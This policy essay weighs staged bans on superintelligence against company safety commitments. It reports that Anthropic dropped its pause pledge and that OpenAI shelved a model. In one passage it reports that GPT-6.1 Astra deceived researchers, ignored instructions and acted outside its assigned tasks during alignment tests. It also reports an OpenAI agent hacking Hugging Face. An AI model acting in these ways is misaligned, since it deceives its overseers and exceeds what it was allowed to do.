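A ban could at first cover only superintelligence itself, but include a way to make it apply at an earlier stage of AI development as AI improves. Campaigners might then get a trigger that many people accept and that still works in time. Companies would lose little when the ban passed, and the tougher restrictions would come when the danger was easier to see. But someone would have to tighten the law when the time came, and the AI companies' own safety policies give some evidence of how likely that is.

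### Three ways to move the trigger

A law could ban superintelligence, attach a list of precursor capabilities like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, and let a regulator add to the list without a new vote by legislators. The Montreal Protocol is an encouraging precedent. In 1987 it only required rich countries to halve their use of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but within five years its members had agreed to end that use by 1996. A two-thirds majority of members can speed up the timetable for a chemical already on the list, and the decision binds every member, but adding a new chemical takes an amendment that each country has to ratify.

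A treaty on superintelligence could copy this by listing many abilities from the start with very loose limits, so that members would only have to vote on changing the limits. It would still be harder to tighten than the Montreal Protocol, because chemical companies had substitutes to sell, while a more capable AI has no obvious substitute.

An *if-then commitment* leaves less to decide later. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, gives the general form: if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not. Karnofsky calls such a capability a tripwire and suggests six:

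- guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction;
- helping a moderately well-funded state to make far worse weapons of this kind;
- making professional persuasion dramatically cheaper;
- greatly strengthening such a state's hacking;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of serious software flaws;
- automating AI research or dramatically accelerating it.

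To qualify, an ability had to create a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. Karnofsky also wanted each tripwire to have a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that was practical to run. For the weapons tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task of equal difficulty. Developers could use tests that were easier to run, as long as a model that failed them would almost certainly fail the hard one. If a model passed the hard test, developers should assume that it might have the ability. The sketch covers only where to put the tripwires, not how to enforce them. A legislature could turn it into a ban by requiring developers to stop development instead of adding safeguards.

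The trigger could also depend on what rivals do. In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause needs rules for what starts it, what ends it and who adjudicates, but it did not settle any of the three.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, explains why a conditional promise might work as long as each side trusts the other. In his example, humanity has a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, you would rather rush too. But if the rival is going slowly, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so you would probably go slowly as well.

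This fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that side will rush whatever the other does. President Trump, who wants America to win the race, may not believe in it. Stokel-Walker quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that Anthropic's call was genuine and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because Elon Musk would never agree to one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control and lists lack of time among the obstacles. Anthropic concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that earlier systems for verifying arms control took decades to build.

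### Anthropic drops its pause

Anthropic once had something close to an if-then ban on itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that a September 2023 policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic removed the commitment on 24 February 2026.

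Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it had found capability thresholds far more ambiguous than expected, so reaching one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND says that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

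Competition made this worse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's view that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

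The ambiguity is probably the most worrying reason for anyone who wants a staged law. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show that its models were unlikely to help people make biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. By the time such studies finish, developers have released stronger models. Karnofsky had joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of the policy. He concludes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to win support for global action.

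He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not reached the next thresholds, since reaching them would have meant a pause or slowdown. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without slowing down, potentially for years.

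Anthropic removed its trigger before it had to be used, but when following it was likely to become expensive. By the autumn the company was at or near its threshold for accelerated AI research. Karnofsky thought the old policy would have required Anthropic to slow down or pause once it crossed that threshold. Under version 3.0, Anthropic mainly has to pursue published safety goals and report on the risks, with outside review. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and Anthropic does not.

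Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word by making the change, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They point out that the pause was never unconditional. The 2023 version let the company loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", and a later version extended this to cases where competitors were about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

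Anthropic did keep a less demanding if-then commitment. When it could no longer rule out the weapons risk in May 2025, it introduced stricter safeguards, including filters that block dangerous answers. Earlier that month, it had narrowed the commitment slightly by deciding that its security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that theft by insiders mattered little for this risk. That may be right, but a regulator should be wary of a company that changes a requirement just before it applies.

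### OpenAI delays, releases and shelves

OpenAI reached its triggers in quick succession in 2026. After its agent hacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking.

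On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Critical rating required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI released the model two days later. The trigger worked as OpenAI had designed it, but it did not stop the company from selling the most dangerous hacking model it had built.

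OpenAI did stop its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend, Astra had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October as a major improvement at working without human help.

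This is good evidence that a leading company will give up a product for safety reasons when rivals are close behind, but weaker evidence that it would stop developing AI. OpenAI shelved one model because it behaved badly, but kept developing AI and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A ban triggered by a model's abilities would also have applied to GPT-6.2, however well it behaved.

| Trigger | When it came due | What the company did |
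|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: weapons risk no longer ruled out | May 2025 | Added safeguards and kept selling |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready | Expected within about two years | Removed the commitment in February 2026 |
| OpenAI: Critical hacking ability | September 2026 | Added safeguards and released the model |
| OpenAI: failed alignment tests | September 2026 | Shelved the model and released a successor in November |

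The companies kept the commitments that required them to add safeguards or give up a single product, but the only commitment that could have stopped a company's development for years did not last.

### Would a law hold better?

A law would remove Anthropic's main reason for giving up its pause, since it would bind American rivals too. It wouldn't bind foreign rivals unless their governments joined in. A company also can't rewrite a law by itself, whereas Anthropic published three more versions of its own policy in April and May.

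Legislatures can rewrite statutes, though, and they often do when a delayed trigger starts to hurt people. In 1997 the US Congress passed a formula that automatically cut doctors' fees under Medicare, the public health programme for older people, whenever spending exceeded a target. The first cut came in 2002. Congress then overrode the formula year after year, and abolished it in 2015. Doctors were well organised and their patients voted. AI companies could put similar pressure on legislatures, because they have money and their customers vote.

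A regulator would also face the inconclusive tests that troubled Anthropic. The company would have even more reason to argue that its model fell just short, because it could no longer drop the rule, and it might avoid running the most revealing tests. It would help if the regulator had its own testers, but their results could still be inconclusive.

Voluntary commitments are weak evidence of how companies that never wanted a rule would behave under one. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own thresholds, ran most of the tests themselves and decided what the results meant. A company that thinks the danger is imaginary would behave differently under a law, possibly much worse. But companies might obey a law they consider unfair more faithfully than a promise they regret, because managers could go to prison for breaking the law.

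Voluntary practice may also influence what a regulator is willing to require. Karnofsky has found that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety measure is feasible without slowing the industry, and that it is much easier to require what companies already do. One possible example is Anthropic's announcement on 30 November that it will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). A regulator could easily make a 14-day wait compulsory, but moving from that to an indefinite stop would be much harder.

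### Why start with a weak ban?

The best argument for staging is that support could grow quickly after an incident. Jain compares AI with abortion in the United States, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. In his poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already most exposed to AI. If people mainly object to dangers they can see, a law that can be tightened after a disaster may suit them better than one that requires sacrifices now.

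Company leaders have changed their positions since February. On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a "speed limit" on AI development, and Sam Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents those limits as a starting point for shared safety standards. Its second principle would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each successive threshold.

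A staged ban becomes stricter over time, whereas OpenAI's proposal could become looser, because Altman wants limits that can rise as confidence in safety grows. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That may be unfair, since a threshold with a strict safety test would be a real limit. But until someone sets the first threshold and chooses who judges the safeguards, a company could accept the proposal without slowing down.

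A weak ban would also create institutions before anyone needed them. A new agency has to hire experts, get access to laboratories and learn to test models, and it can do this before the law forbids anything that companies are selling. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes", and thinks it is worth doing even for people who are unsure whether the brakes will be needed. The essay *We're Not Ready* similarly supports some bans that begin with weak enforcement, because they would signal to other countries that the threat is serious. It is much more critical of a pause with spotty enforcement that rests on executive orders the next president would probably cancel. A ban designed to tighten later therefore probably needs to be passed as a statute.

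### Why the tightening may never come

A weak law can satisfy the demand for a strong one. Once Congress had "banned superintelligence", politicians could tell worried voters that they had dealt with the problem. Campaigners would then have to explain why the ban they had celebrated was not enough to voters, many of whom already prefer safety standards to a ban on stronger systems.

The companies would meanwhile become harder to restrain. Anthropic now has public shareholders who would lose money if the ban were tightened, and as the companies grow, more customers and employees would lose something too. A company that expected a stricter rule could also rush to finish its next model first, especially if the law left existing models in use, so the promise of a tighter ban might speed up development.

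Governments do not necessarily react to warning signs. Anthropic hoped its thresholds would prompt them to act, but found that political engagement was not happening "organically as AI becomes more capable". The European Union responded slowly even to the hacking incidents of 2026. If lead time is short, a regulator that waits for a disaster and then spends a year tightening the law will be too late.

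### Comparing the chances

A ban prevents superintelligence only if a legislature passes it and it then binds in time. The following numbers are invented to show how the two requirements interact:

| Ban | Chance of enactment | Chance that it then binds in time | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Early | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| Staged | 35% | 50% chance of tightening × 60% | 10.5% |

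Staging comes out ahead here because it gives up only five points of enactment for a much better chance of binding in time. The early ban loses to the endpoint ban by a single point, even though it is more than three times as likely to work once it passes. It draws level if its chance of enactment is:

8% ÷ 70% ≈ 11.4%

Its supporters therefore only need to raise its chance of passing from 10% to a little over 11%, which doesn't require making it popular. To match the staged ban, they would need to raise it to 15%.

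The staged figure is slightly harsh, because it assumes that a law nobody tightens always fails. If such a law still had the endpoint ban's 20% chance of working, staging would succeed 14% of the time:

35% × (50% × 60% + 50% × 20%) = 14%

That is probably too generous, because a government that ignored the earlier warnings is unlikely to act quickly on the last one. The next table gives both versions for other invented inputs.

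| What changes | Endpoint | Early | Staged, if an untightened law fails | Staged, if it works as well as the endpoint ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of tightening falls to 25% | 8% | 7% | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| Early ban's enactment chance doubles to 20% | 8% | 14% | 10.5% | 14% |
| Companies fight the power to tighten, so the staged ban's enactment chance falls to 20% | 8% | 7% | 6% | 8% |
| Short lead time: the bans bind in time with chances of 5%, 60% and 30% | 2% | 6% | 5.3% | 6.1% |
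| Long lead time: 50%, 90% and 80% | 20% | 9% | 14% | 22.8% |

Each ban ranks first in at least one case in the table. Someone who expects a long lead time can reasonably prefer the endpoint ban, but that ban is almost worthless if the lead time is short. The case for staging depends heavily on what happens if nobody tightens the law. If a loose ban still gives some protection, staging is hard to beat. If it only makes people feel safe, staging needs a fairly high chance of later tightening, about 38% in the original example, to match the endpoint ban.

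The second number in each row also depends on why Congress passed the law. A Congress frightened enough to enact an early ban would probably enforce it well, while one that passed a staged ban because it cost nothing might never tighten it.

### Making the tightening automatic

Legislators could make later tightening more likely by making it the default. The law could move the trigger to automated AI research on a fixed date, unless the regulator certified that the move was unnecessary. It could also put the burden of proof on the developer, so that a stricter rule applied once a company could no longer show that its model *lacked* a listed ability. Anthropic has acted on that kind of uncertainty over weapons, and OpenAI has done so over hacking. Shifting the burden would prevent a company from carrying on as before after an unclear test result, although it would not make the tests any clearer.

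Suppose that automatic tightening raised the chance of tightening from 50% to 80%. The staged ban would then succeed 16.8% of the time instead of 10.5%, if it were just as likely to pass. It would probably be less likely to pass, because companies would recognise it as an early ban with a delay. But its chance of enactment could fall from 35% to about 22% before the automatic version became worse than the original:

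10.5% ÷ (80% × 60%) ≈ 22%

Automatic rules can also be wrong. Karnofsky came to think that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had expected, and a date chosen in 2027 might look like a mistake by 2029. Congress would need a way to postpone the change, and the Medicare formula shows how readily Congress might use it. If each postponement required a recorded vote, and the regulator had to publish its test results beforehand, politicians would at least have to take responsibility for the delay.
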